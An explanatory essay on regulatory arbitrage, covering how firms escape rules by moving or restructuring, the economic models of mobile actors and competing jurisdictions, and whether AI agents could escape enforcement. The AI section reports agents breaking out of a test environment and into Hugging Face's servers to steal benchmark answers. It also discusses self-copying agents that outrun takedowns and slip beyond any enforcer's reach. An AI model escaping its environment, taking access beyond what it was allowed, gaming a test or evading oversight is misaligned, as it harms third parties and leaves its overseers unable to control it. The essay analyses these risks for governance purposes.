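# Regulatory arbitrage: how firms escape rules by moving or changing form, and whether AI agents could do the same

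## What regulatory arbitrage is and why AI agents raise the question again

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its economic substance stays much the same. For example, a company might book its profits in a low-tax country where it has an address but few staff, or a shipowner might register a vessel in a country the ship may never visit. In both cases the business continues much as before, but under different rules enforced by a different authority. The term comes from finance, where arbitrage means buying something cheaply in one market and selling it for more in another.

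Later legal scholars often start from the definition in Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (Texas Law Review, 2010), in which parties restructure a deal to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". Such gaps exist because legislators have to write their categories in advance, and no set of categories fits every real arrangement. In Fleischer's oldest example, small Roman landowners sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no tax. They went on farming the same land under a landlord's protection until the emperor Valens outlawed the practice in 368.

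Ordinary arbitrage shrinks the price difference it exploits, because buying raises the lower price and selling reduces the higher one, but regulatory arbitrage does not. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) gives the example of a financial institution that holds a $100 share. If the rules require it to set aside capital at a cost of 1 percent, the holding costs $101 in all. A derivative, a contract that yields the same gains and losses as the share, might carry a charge of only half a percent and so cost $100.50. The 50-cent difference in regulatory cost lasts until someone changes the rule, however many institutions switch to the derivative.

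### Three routes out of a rule

The most familiar route is to relocate. A tax haven is a jurisdiction that offers outsiders low tax, secrecy or both. A multinational can use one without moving any factories, for instance by having a subsidiary there own its patents and collect the payments for them. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, recounts how Apple put billions in profits into subsidiaries that exploited differences between American and Irish law, then shifted the strategy to Jersey, in the Channel Islands, after Irish officials cracked down. Shipowners can relocate on paper too, because a ship is subject mainly to the law of the country whose flag it flies. An owner who uses a flag of convenience registers the ship in a country with which the owner has little other connection, as when a German owner registers a ship in Liberia.

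An actor can also escape a rule without moving, by splitting up the activity the rule covers. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses but is expensive. So a bank may sell a batch of loans to a separate company that exists only to hold them and pays for them by selling securities to investors. The borrowers owe what they owed before, but the loans are no longer on the bank's books, which removes much of the requirement to fund them with shareholders' money. Partnoy, in *Shapeshifting Corporations*, treats structured investment vehicles, one type of such company, as part of a broader pattern of firms changing form by creating new legal entities. A firm that lends or funds itself as a bank does, without being regulated as one, is called a shadow bank, a term that includes ordinary mortgage companies.

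An actor can also change the legal form of its activity and little else. Many labor protections apply to employees but not to independent contractors, and Uber organized its business so that its drivers would not count as employees, though the driving is the same either way.

Pollman, following the legal scholar Annelise Riles, distinguishes only two kinds of arbitrage, "jurisdictional" and "categorical". Splitting up an activity and relabeling it would both be "categorical", since each exploits a difference between legal categories and doesn't require moving abroad. For enforcement, though, the important difference is what officials can do afterwards. A court can decide that a contractor was an employee all along, but it has a harder time acting against a company whose assets, records and directors are all in another country.

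### Avoidance and evasion

Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that a rule does not apply, while evasion means breaking a rule that does apply, usually by concealment. For example, a company that declares its Jersey subsidiary to the tax office is avoiding tax, while a person who hides a bank account there is evading it. Fleischer calls regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal". Partnoy wants scholars to drop that phrase and ask, among other things, whether the people who made the deal reasonably believed that it deserved favorable treatment.

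They disagree about a gray zone for which the legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision". Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, apply the idea to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. They count a maneuver as avoision if it obeys the letter of the law, runs against the law's purpose and benefits the firm. In one of their hypothetical cases, a firm adds a human reviewer to an automated system so it can argue that the combination no longer meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The reviewer may add little safety, because people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's advice.

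Arbitrage is not inherently bad. Fleischer concedes that the ideal amount is not zero, because escaping a rule that mainly serves the lobby that pressed for it may leave society better off. The line between legal avoidance and illegal evasion also affects measurement. Evaders try not to leave the filings that avoiders usually leave, so estimates of evasion rely much more on inference.

### Why a penalty needs someone within reach

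An enforcer is a state, regulator or other body that makes a rule and punishes those who break it, and an actor is whoever the rule is supposed to govern. Economists call a set of rules, rewards and penalties a mechanism when it is designed to get self-interested actors to produce a particular result. A pollution fine is a simple mechanism that leads factory owners to buy filters if the fine exceeds the price of a filter.

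That reasoning assumes the factory stays. Suppose a filter costs $10 million a year, the fine is $15 million, and the owner could move production to a country with no such rule at a loss of $6 million a year. This loss is the moving cost, which includes everything an actor loses by leaving an enforcer's reach, such as customers, suppliers and reputation. The owner can buy the filter, pollute and pay the fine, or leave, and leaving is cheapest. Doubling the fine changes nothing, because only an owner who stays and pollutes pays it. To change the owner's choice, the enforcer has to make the rule cheaper to obey, make leaving more expensive, or persuade the other country to adopt the same rule. The fine fails because the rule violates what mechanism design calls the participation constraint, the condition that an actor must do at least as well under a mechanism as by leaving it.

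Penalties, then, bind only those who stay within reach. Clever incentives cannot remove this limit, because incentive design already assumes that someone can keep the actors from leaving. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* (Cowen and Pearson, 2026), an essay on whether AI agents should have to hold assets, makes the related point that the threat of losing money works only on those who have some and will still be around to lose it. The essay also gives a banking example of the participation constraint, though it doesn't use that term. If American banks had to meet an 80 percent capital requirement, a good deal of lending would move to firms outside the banking rules.

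In practice, moving is often difficult. Pollman asks why there is not more regulatory arbitrage when so many differences between laws could be exploited, and part of her answer is that laws come in bundles. A firm that leaves a strict jurisdiction may also leave behind its investors and the people it hires. Her *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that California has been one of the world's great incubators of companies despite its high taxes and operating costs. Fleischer adds legal, professional, ethical and political restraints. But switching jurisdictions can be easy when little has to move. In 2018, shortly before a stricter European privacy law took effect, Facebook rewrote its terms of service to shift responsibility for the data of 1.5 billion users from its Irish office to its American headquarters.

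Fleischer writes that arbitrage makes broad areas of antitrust, banking, securities and tax law "effectively optional" for sophisticated clients. Many firms will still obey a rule they could escape, because obeying costs them less than escaping. But the enforcer can no longer impose a burden on them that exceeds the cost of escape. The full burden then falls on those who cannot leave or cannot afford the lawyers, whom Fleischer takes to be mostly small businesses, young companies and family firms.

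### What an AI agent would have to move

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, contracting or running software, over many steps and with little human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a typical agent, in which a general-purpose model plans and reasons, and uses tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface to carry out its plans.

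When an AI agent does harm, an enforcer can often find a company behind it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. Cowen and Pearson observe that Hugging Face would have had an obvious party to sue. But they worry about untethered agents, whose actions nobody can in practice trace to an accountable person or firm. The creator of such an agent may have died, released it on purpose, or put it behind a shell company with no assets to seize.

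An AI company that moves its servers abroad to escape a law is engaging in ordinary regulatory arbitrage, and it still has owners, staff and a bank. An AI agent that moved itself would be a less familiar kind of actor. It would need several things at its destination, some of which are much easier to move than others.

An AI agent's model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, copies may already be in many countries. An agent can't take its compute, the chips and data centers it runs on, to another country, but with money it could rent compute from a foreign provider. Money is fairly easy to move. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, point out that controlling a cryptocurrency wallet requires a secret key, not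 a verified identity. Cowen and Pearson answer that the money in the wallet is of little use until it is spent, and that humans sell the things agents need most, above all computing hardware and energy, through channels that human law can reach.

AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, as *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) stresses, so it may be hard to identify which one caused a harm. This makes it easier for an agent to shed a bad record. Taking a good record abroad is harder, because countries have not yet agreed to recognize agent identities verified elsewhere, according to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of agent identity in China. Customers stay where they are even if a provider moves, and the European Union's AI Act makes use of this by covering some providers established elsewhere when people in the Union use their systems'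 output.

Qu and colleagues imagine an agent that earns enough to cover its own costs and copies itself to new hosts faster than anyone can take the copies down. They argue that rules tied to a place or a legal entity may work less well against such an agent. They also acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote, in April 2026, and that one obstacle is earning more than the agent costs to run. Noam Kolt (2026), in the Notre Dame Law Review, raises a separate concern that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might fail on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. That would be a problem even if an agent never moved. Mobility adds a different problem, because even an agent that responds to incentives could choose whose incentives apply to it.

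An AI agent would need somewhere to go, and at least one government has shown an interest. Argentina's government has proposed a law for "non-human corporations" run by AI. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, so an enforcer would still have people to pursue. Experts consulted by the news agency EFE still warned of a "laboratory of artificial impunity" in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). In late September 2026, the plan was still a bill.

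As long as an AI agent depends on at least one thing that is hard to move or replace, whoever controls that thing has some power over the agent. If weights, compute, money, identity and customers all became easy to move or replace, a single enforcer could impose only the rules that the agent or its owner would accept anyway. Compute looks like the best candidate for a chokepoint, which is a supplier or intermediary that an actor cannot do without and that an enforcer can reach.

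### The kinds of evidence

Most of what is known about mobile actors concerns firms, ships and money. Formal models show what follows from a given cost of leaving, but they assume that cost rather than measure it. Legal analysis can identify the gaps in a rule and the powers officials have to close them, but not how often either is used. Fleischer interviewed about a dozen lawyers he already knew, but says the interviews are not empirical data and warns that measuring arbitrage is exceedingly difficult.

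Statistical studies of banks and tax havens estimate how large the effects are, but they have trouble establishing cause because a firm may move for several reasons at once, and they can only estimate hidden wealth. Ship records cover a long period in unusual detail, but a ship must eventually enter a port, where an inspector can board it, and software has no exact equivalent of that inspection. Studies of countries that sell permissive rules cover only a few places, mostly ones that succeeded at selling them.

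In field tests, researchers approach banks or company-formation agents under a pretext and record who asks for identification. These tests capture real behavior, but usually only its first step. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of an exit option, but the stakes are small and leaving takes one click. The case records of AI companies are the most relevant evidence, but there are few of them. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act as of mid-2025, when much of the law had yet to take effect. Direct measurements of what AI agents can do go out of date within months, and tests in which an agent copies itself across a network have not yet required it to pay rent, find customers or hide from anyone looking for it.

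## Models of one enforcer whose actors can leave

An enforcer who knew that the factory owner would lose $6 million a year by moving could keep the rule's burden just below that amount. But most enforcers deal with many actors whose moving costs differ, and an actor that wants lighter treatment has good reason to say that leaving would be easy. Economists have worked on this problem since the late 1980s, mostly with models in which a single enforcer sets the terms and each actor either accepts them or leaves.

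### The participation constraint when leaving is worth more to some

Economists call what an actor privately knows about itself, such as its costs, its type, and write it as θ. Let U(θ) be what an actor of type θ gets by staying under a mechanism, and Û(θ) what it gets by leaving. Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, write the participation constraint as

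U(θ) ≥ Û(θ) for every θ.

For a mobile firm, Û(θ) is the profit it would make under another country's rules minus its moving cost. If several countries would take the firm, Û(θ) is the highest of these values. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (2025) covers this case, in which a mechanism must give each type at least the expected payoff from its favorite option on a menu of alternatives.

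Textbook models usually make Û the same for everyone. The actors that gain least from staying are then the only ones on the verge of leaving, and the enforcer can design the terms around them. Lewis and Sappington (1989), in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, began the study of cases where Û varies with type. In their model, a regulated firm privately knows its fixed cost and its marginal cost (the cost of each extra unit), and a high marginal cost goes with a low fixed cost. A regulated firm normally overstates its costs to win better terms. This firm cannot overstate one cost without understating the other, so its incentives to overstate the two costs conflict.

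In *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, Aguirre and Beitia (2014) explain that the regulator's best response pushes some firms above the efficient level of activity and others below it, and offers identical terms to a range of firms in the middle, rather than simply softening the rule. In *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, Jullien (2000) treated the problem more generally and found that actors in the middle of the range may gain nothing from taking part, or may be excluded.

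These results help an enforcer when the value of leaving is correlated with something else about the actor. Suppose the firms that find a pollution rule most expensive are old steelworks that could hardly move. A firm that pleads high costs to get a lighter rule then also reveals that it is unlikely to leave. But if moving costs are unrelated to anything the enforcer can observe, every firm can threaten to leave, and the enforcer cannot tell which threats are real. It can soften the rule for every firm, accept that some will leave, or pay firms to stay, including many that would have stayed anyway.

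### An illustration with numbers

The following numbers are invented to show how the trade-off works. A rule demands that each firm reduce the harm it does by x units, at a cost to the firm of x²/2. Moving costs are spread evenly between 0 and M. A firm leaves if its moving cost is below x²/2, and it goes on doing the same harm from abroad. The share of firms that leave is therefore x²/2M, up to the point where all of them have gone, and the harm prevented per firm, counting those that left, is

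x(1 − x²/2M).

A higher x gets more out of each firm that stays, but fewer firms stay. The expression is largest at x = √(2M/3), where one third of firms leave regardless of M.

| Demand x | Share leaving, M = 24 | Harm prevented, M = 24 | Share leaving, M = 6 | Harm prevented, M = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 1.83 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 33% | 2.67 | 100% | 0 |
| 6 | 75% | 1.50 | 100% | 0 |
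| 10 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

With M = 24, the best demand is 4, which prevents 2.67 units of harm per firm. With M = 6, it is 2, which prevents 1.33. Quartering the moving cost therefore only halves the harm prevented, provided the enforcer notices the change and lowers its demand. An enforcer who kept demanding 4 would lose every firm and prevent nothing, as would one who demanded 10 at M = 24.

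An enforcer can pay firms to stay. At M = 24, complying with a demand of 4 costs each firm 8, so paying 8 to every firm that stays would keep them all and raise the harm prevented from 2.67 to 4. Two thirds of the firms would have stayed without the payment. If the enforcer could see moving costs, it would pay only the other third, and would pay each of them only the difference between 8 and its moving cost. That would average 1.33 across all firms, a sixth of what it pays when only the firms know their moving costs.

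### A carbon price for firms that can move

Ahlvik and Liski (2021), in *Global Externalities, Local Policies, and Firm Selection*, ask how one country should price carbon emissions when firms can take them elsewhere. A shop has no interest in what a customer does after walking out, but a climate regulator still cares what a departed firm emits, because the damage is the same wherever the emissions occur. Each firm in the model privately knows its moving cost m and its cost of eliminating a unit of emissions. It stays if

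net cost at home ≤ m + net cost abroad,

where net cost means what the firm spends on cutting emissions or paying the carbon price, minus any payment from the government. In the main version of the model, the other country has no carbon policy, so firms that move there cut nothing.

The government counts damage of D per unit of emissions and the value that firms add to the home economy. It also counts an extra cost λ for every euro of public money, because taxes distort the economy. Economists usually recommend a carbon price equal to the damage, which here becomes D/(1 + λ). If no firm can move, Ahlvik and Liski find that the price p should be lower than that:

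p = D/(1 + λ) − [λ/(1 + λ)] × F(p)/f(p).

F(p) is the share of firms that can cut emissions for less than p, and f(p) is the density of firms at cost p. The government gives up some emission cuts to raise more revenue, because a lower carbon price lets it impose a higher flat tax on every firm, including those that can cut cheaply.

When firms can move, the answer depends on what tools the government has. If it can change only the carbon price, it should lower it, as industries that threaten to leave usually recommend. If it can also make a flat payment to every firm that stays, the price should be higher than for immobile firms:

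p = D/(1 + λ) − μ/[(1 + λ)φ].

Here φ is the density of staying firms whose cost of cutting is exactly p, and μ is the net social gain from paying slightly more to firms that stay and pollute. If such payments would waste money, μ is negative and the price rises even above D/(1 + λ). This is because a firm that would pollute at home will pollute just as much abroad, so keeping it does nothing for the climate, while a firm that can cut cheaply will do so only if it stays. A high carbon price combined with a flat payment steers money toward firms that can cut cheaply, because a polluting firm must return much or all of the payment.

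Ahlvik and Liski apply the model to five industries that produce 62 percent of the industrial emissions in the European Union's carbon market. They set D at €40 per ton and λ at 0.6, so the price based on damage alone is €25. The best price is €18.2 if firms cannot move and between €21.3 and €23.4 if they can. A cement plant would receive €12.7 per ton of its original emissions and pay €23.4 for each ton it continued to emit, a net charge of €10.7 per ton if it cut nothing. In iron and steel, the payment is larger than the carbon price, so a plant would gain €5.8 per ton even if it cut nothing. The policy would cut emissions by about 82 million tons, net of emissions that move abroad, compared with 73 million if no firm could move.

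So mobility need not lead to a laxer rule. But the government in this model uses public money to satisfy the participation constraint, and an enforcer without a budget would still have to lower the price.

### Income tax when people can emigrate

Lehmann, Simula and Trannoy (2014), in *Tax Me If You Can! Optimal Nonlinear Income Tax between Competing Governments*, study the same constraint in income tax. Their model has two countries, but each government chooses its best tax while taking the other's as given, which is a problem for one enforcer. People differ in skill w and in migration cost m, and the government can observe neither. Someone born in country A emigrates if

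m < U_B(w) − U_A(w),

where U_A(w) and U_B(w) measure how well a person of that skill can live in each country after tax. Each government taxes only its residents, on their income alone, and tries to make its worst-off people as well off as possible.

The key quantity is η(w), the proportion by which the number of taxpayers of skill w grows when each has one more dollar to spend. If the government could see skill, the best tax on everyone but the least skilled would be

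T(w) = 1/η(w).

To see why, suppose the government raises the tax on each of N people by one dollar. It collects N dollars from the increase but drives away ηN people who were each paying T, so it loses ηNT dollars. The increase stops being worthwhile when ηT reaches 1. For example, if an extra $1,000 of tax would drive out 1 percent of a group, the best tax on each member is $100,000.

Because the government sees only income, it also has to avoid discouraging work. Under common assumptions about the highest earners, the tax rate on their last dollar should be

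1/(1 + kε + ν),

where k describes how quickly high incomes thin out, ε how strongly earnings respond to tax, and ν how strongly the number of taxpayers responds to a 1 percent change in what they can spend. With k = 1.5 and ε = 0.25, the rate is 72.7 percent if nobody can emigrate. It falls to 61.5 percent if ν is 0.25.

That average response alone does not determine the tax schedule. Lehmann and colleagues simulated three economies based on American incomes, each with an average ν of 0.25 among the top 1 percent but a different pattern of mobility across skill levels. In one, the tax on high earners stayed close to what a closed country would charge. In another, where η rose with skill within the top 1 percent, the total tax bill fell as income rose above about $2.9 million, so the very richest paid less than people somewhat below them. In a 2013 working-paper version, they estimated that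 the possibility of migration lowered the welfare of the worst-off by between 0.4 and 5.3 percent and raised that of the top 1 percent by between 18.9 and 29.3 percent.

If the two countries are identical, nobody in the model moves. The threat of moving alone changes the taxes, so a researcher who counted emigrants would find none and could wrongly conclude that mobility had no effect.

### What real moving costs are

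The moving costs in these models are assumptions based on weak evidence. Ahlvik and Liski relied on a survey that asked managers whether carbon pricing would force them to outsource production or close a site, and how their answer would change with free permits for 80 percent of their emissions. The answers implied that 46 percent of cement production would be outsourced or shut down without free permits, and 20 percent with them. For glass, the figures were 14 and 5 percent.

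Managers had a reason to exaggerate how readily their firms would move, since the European Union gives more free permits to industries it considers likely to leave. Ahlvik and Liski cite studies that found no relocation. They argue that this may be a sign of failure, because a government that loses no firms is probably paying them too much. But the studies would also have found no relocation if moving were far more expensive than the managers had said, and the model cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

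The evidence on emigration is similarly thin. Lehmann and colleagues cite research on European football players in which the response to tax was about 0.15 for domestic players and about 1 for foreign ones. They found no evidence on how η changes with skill, though this relationship largely determined their simulation results.

Moving costs also differ by type of firm. *Exporting pollution* (2021), a study of where multinationals emit carbon dioxide, notes that they can shift dirty production more cheaply than purely domestic firms because they already have facilities abroad. Multinationals based in countries with strict rules were more likely to pollute abroad but emitted somewhat less in total, which suggests that relocation offsets some, but not all, of the rules' effect. There is even less evidence on AI agents' moving costs.

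### Attaching the rule to something that cannot move

The main reply to these models is that an enforcer can often choose what its rule applies to. A company can escape a rule for firms with a head office in the country by moving the office. If the rule instead covers anyone who sells to the country's residents, a company that moves its office must still comply or give up those customers, and the profit it would lose on them becomes part of its moving cost. A tax on land works in the same way, because the tax office can still seize the land if the owner emigrates. The European Union's carbon market covers flights between European airports, and an airline can avoid it only by giving up those routes.

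In the illustration, suppose moving costs have fallen to between 0 and 6, but a firm that leaves also loses customers worth 8 to it. A demand of 4 costs each firm 8, so none of them leaves, however low its moving costs, and the rule prevents 4 units of harm per firm instead of 1.33. But if the customers were worth only 1, the best demand would be about 2.2 and would prevent about 1.7 units, little more than 1.33. The approach depends on how much profit a firm would lose by leaving and could not replace elsewhere, so it works much better for a large, rich market than for a small one.

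A country can also tax its citizens wherever they live, as the United States does. Lehmann and colleagues point out that moving abroad then does not change the tax schedule they face. The country needs other governments to tell it what its citizens earn, however, and in 2014 the agreements to share this information were nonbinding and very incomplete. Some countries, including Canada and South Africa, have instead introduced departure taxes, which directly raise the cost of moving.

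A government cannot tax a firm in another country, but it can offer to pay for emission cuts there. Ahlvik and Liski calculate that it should pay between 8 and 33 percent of the home carbon price, because a more generous offer would encourage firms to leave. In the five industries they study, this would buy 1.2 million tons of additional cuts for €8.5 million.

Restricting market access works less well when the harm has little to do with the sale. A European rule about cement sales doesn't apply to a plant that leaves Europe and sells its cement elsewhere. A company may also make one version of a product for the strict market and another for everyone else. The enforcer must also be able to find out who is selling to its residents and stop those who break the rule, which is easier with cement than with software.

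## Models of several rule-makers competing for the same actors

The country a firm might move to also sets its own rules, and may set them to attract that firm. Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether such competition does good or harm. Much of the disagreement is over what moves, how governments tax it, and who bears the consequences.

### Choosing a town and moving capital

Governments have trouble finding out which public services people want, because residents who admit to wanting a park may be charged for it. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that local governments can avoid this problem when people are able to move between towns. A family that moves to a town with good schools and high taxes shows that it considers the schools worth the taxes. If enough towns offer different combinations of services and taxes, people sort themselves into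 the towns they prefer, and officials don't have to guess what residents want.

Tiebout assumed that people move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so jobs don't tie them down. He also assumed that nothing a town does helps or harms its neighbors, and that each town tries to reach a best size, set by something it cannot expand, such as a beach. Wilson's survey *Theories of Tax Competition* adds that modern versions of the model rely on a head tax, a fixed sum per resident equal to the cost of serving that resident.

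Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, reached a gloomier result by changing what moves and how governments tax it. In their model people stay put and capital moves, meaning the money invested in buildings and machines. Each government pays for residents' services at least partly with a tax T on the capital K within its borders, and expects to lose φ units of capital for each unit of tax. It stops raising the tax when

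value of one more dollar of services = 1/(1 − Tφ/K).

The term Tφ/K is the percentage of its capital that a government expects to lose when it raises the tax by 1 percent. If that is 0.2 percent, the right-hand side is 1.25. Residents would then be willing to give up $1.25 of private spending for another dollar of services, but the government still won't provide it.

Yet no capital leaves, because the jurisdictions are identical and the total amount of capital is fixed, so all of them set the same tax and keep what they had. They would also lose no capital if they all raised the tax together, but each fears losing capital if it raises the tax alone. Wilson (1986), in *A theory of interregional tax competition*, also modeled governments that hold down taxes and spending to compete for capital. His later survey attributes the waste to each government ignoring the tax revenue its neighbors gain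 from the capital it drives out.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, governments that could use a head tax freely would set the capital tax to zero and provide the efficient level of services. *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (Calabrese, Epple and Romano, 2011) similarly found that competing towns can be efficient with head taxes, while property taxes cause large losses. But governments seldom rely on head taxes, partly because voters consider them unfair. Wilson recalls that a poll tax helped drive Margaret Thatcher from office.

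For regulatory arbitrage, the most important assumption in Tiebout's model is that one community's choices have no spillovers on others. A family that picks a town with few police officers bears most of the risk itself. A shipowner who picks a lax flag puts much of the risk on the crew and on other countries' coasts, so the choice doesn't show what the people bearing that risk would accept. Tiebout noted that a town suffers if its neighbor enforces the law badly, and suggested that serious spillovers may call for a larger authority. He also regarded moving costs as a defect, because they keep people from showing their preferences by moving. In Zodrow and Mieszkowski's model, capital moves at no cost, but a government can still tax it because as some capital leaves, the rest earns a higher pre-tax return.

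### Why small countries undercut

Lowering charges to draw in firms is especially attractive to a country that collects little from the firms it already has. Suppose a large country has 1,000 firms, a small one has 10, and both charge each firm 20 a year. If the small country cuts its charge to 1 and 300 of the large country's firms move there, its revenue rises from 200 to 310, because it loses 190 from its own firms and gains 300 from the newcomers.

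The large country now collects 20 from each of its remaining 700 firms, or 14,000. Matching the small country's charge of 1 would bring all its firms home but raise only 1,000, and cutting to 10 would raise at most 10,000. So it keeps its charge at 20 and collects 6,000 less than it did before the firms left, while the small country collects 110 more.

Kanbur and Keen (1993), in *Jeux Sans Frontieres*, analyzed this kind of contest for two countries whose shoppers can cross the border to avoid sales tax. The same reasoning applies to firms. Suppose both countries want as much revenue as possible, and the cost of moving between them is spread evenly among firms from 0 to M. If s is the small country's size as a fraction of the large one's, neither country can gain by changing its charge alone when

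large country's charge = M(2 + s)/3
small country's charge = M(1 + 2s)/3.

With M = 30 and the same numbers of firms as before, the charges settle at about 20 and 10, and 330 firms move. If M fell to 15, both charges and both revenues would halve, but 330 firms would still move. Counting moves would therefore not reveal the effect of cheaper moving on charges and revenues.

Kanbur and Keen compared two remedies. The table applies them to the example with M = 30.

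| Arrangement | Large country's charge | Small country's charge | Firms that move | Large country's revenue | Small country's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 20.1 | 10.2 | 330 | 13,467 | 3,468 |
| Both must charge 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15,000 | 150 |
| Neither may charge less than 15 | 22.5 | 15 | 250 | 16,875 | 3,900 |

A common charge hurts the small country, which can no longer undercut the large one, so it would refuse to sign. A minimum charge helps both, because the large country can raise its own charge once the small one has to charge more. Kanbur and Keen found that these results hold for any common or minimum charge between the two original ones.

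This result depends on the model's assumptions, however. Yaşar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, let prices before tax differ between the two countries and found several possible outcomes. In some, people from the small country shop in the large one. A common rate can then help the small country, and a minimum rate can reduce a country's revenue. Agrawal (2024), in *Limits to Competition*, extended the model to three countries, two of them the same size. A minimum rate raised revenue in all three if the third country was larger than the other two. If the third was smaller, a minimum rate did so only when the difference in size was modest. Total revenue was higher still when a coalition of two countries chose a common rate. Such a coalition can choose a higher rate than any that competition produced, whereas proposed minimum rates usually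 fall within the range of existing rates.

Small countries also have an advantage when capital moves, rather than shoppers or whole firms. A large country's tax lowers what investors earn everywhere, which leaves them less to gain by leaving, but a small country's tax has almost no effect on earnings elsewhere. The large country can therefore tax more heavily. Wilson's survey notes that a small enough country can end up better off than it would be without tax competition.

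### Are tax havens parasites or useful?

A small country can attract a business's profits without attracting the business. *Tax Competition with Parasitic Tax Havens* (Slemrod and Wilson, 2006) models tax havens as sellers of concealment. Firms pay havens to hide income, governments pay inspectors to find it, and both expenses are pure waste. When a government raises its tax, firms buy more concealment, so the cost of investing there rises by more than the extra revenue the government collects. Governments therefore set taxes even lower than they would under ordinary tax competition. In the model, eliminating the havens makes the other countries better off. Closing only the larger havens can benefit everyone, including the remaining havens, because concealment becomes more expensive and firms buy less of it.

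Hong and Smart (2006), in *In praise of tax havens*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Their government wants to tax local entrepreneurs, who cannot leave, and give the money to workers. It would like to spare multinationals, which bring in capital and raise wages, but it cannot tell which firms are which and must tax all of them at one rate t. A multinational can borrow from its own subsidiary in a haven and deduct the interest. If investors require a return of r, and such loans pay for a share b of an investment, the investment must earn

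r(1 − bt)/(1 − t)

before tax. With r at 5 percent and t at 40 percent, the required return is 8.3 percent without the loan and 6.7 percent if the loan covers half the investment. The local entrepreneur still pays the full 40 percent. The haven gives mobile firms a discount that the government could not have targeted itself, and some tax planning therefore benefits its citizens. If the tax rate is no higher than 50 percent, more planning even leads the government to raise the rate so far that multinationals pay more than before.

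The models differ on whether the government has immobile firms that it wants to tax heavily but cannot single out directly. In Slemrod and Wilson's model, investors can move any firm's capital elsewhere, so a tax discount for mobile firms has no purpose. They add that governments spend heavily on fighting havens, which would be strange if havens helped them. Hong and Smart have a partial answer. In their model, multinationals want more tax planning than is good for the country, so a government could sensibly tolerate some of it while fighting the rest.

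Wilson (2014), in *Tax Havens in a World of Competing Countries*, notes that poor information and politics may both prevent a government from favoring mobile firms directly in its tax code. He also points out that a discount that helps one country may hurt when every country offers it. Suppose two equal countries have 1,000 firms each, with moving costs spread evenly from 0 to 30. If each country must charge all firms the same rate, both charge 30 and collect 30,000. If each may offer foreign firms a lower rate, they charge their own firms 20 and visitors 10, a third of all firms move, and each country collects about 16,700. Wilson reports that allowing discounts can instead raise more revenue if many firms have very low moving costs, because countries that must charge everyone the same rate then undercut each other sharply.

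Whether havens do harm depends on facts the models assume, especially how many firms could leave and how well a tax office can identify those firms. Hong and Smart's argument also concerns revenue, and safety rules are different because the people a factory injures gain nothing when the most mobile factories are exempt.

### Actors bound to every rule-maker and actors free to choose

The tax models mostly assume that each firm answers to one government at a time. In common agency, several rule-makers try to steer the same actor at once. *Common Agency* (1986), by Bernheim and Whinston, sets out the general model, in which each rule-maker separately offers payments that depend on the results of the actor's conduct. They found that whatever conduct the combined offers produce, they always produce it at the lowest possible cost. But if the rule-makers cannot observe the conduct and the actor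 dislikes risk, the conduct generally differs from what the rule-makers would have chosen together.

An actor may be bound to all the rule-makers or free to choose among them. A factory that needs permits from both a national agency and a town is bound to both, and its only alternative is to close. The participation constraint is then a single condition:

U(both) ≥ U(neither).

A company deciding whether to hold licenses in two countries can also drop one of them, which adds two conditions:

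U(both) ≥ U(first alone) and U(both) ≥ U(second alone).

A ship, which sails under one flag, is freer still, since its owner can play each registry off against all the others.

Having several rule-makers can raise or lower the total charge on firms, depending on whether firms need permits from all of them or just one. Suppose the value of staying in business is spread evenly among firms from 0 to 30. A single rule-maker seeking revenue would charge 15, keep half the firms and collect 7.5 per original firm. If firms need permits from two separate rule-makers, each charges 10, because neither counts the revenue the other loses when a firm closes. The total charge is then 20, only a third of the firms survive, and the two rule-makers together collect 6.7 per original firm. But if a permit from either one is enough and switching is free, each undercuts the other until the charge reaches zero.

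A country that extends its law to foreign firms is trying to bind actors who could otherwise choose their rules. If only one country does this, firms lose one way to avoid regulation, but if many do, the danger shifts from rules that are too light to overlapping rules that no one has designed as a whole.

### Why an enforcer cannot simply ask

Most results on a single enforcer rely on a theorem called the revelation principle. Under this theorem, the enforcer can replace any mechanism, even one with forms, hearings and bargaining, by asking each actor its type and promising to give it what that type would have obtained for itself under the original mechanism. The actor has no reason to lie, since it already gets what it would have chosen. Economists can therefore look for the best mechanism among those in which the enforcer only asks actors their type.

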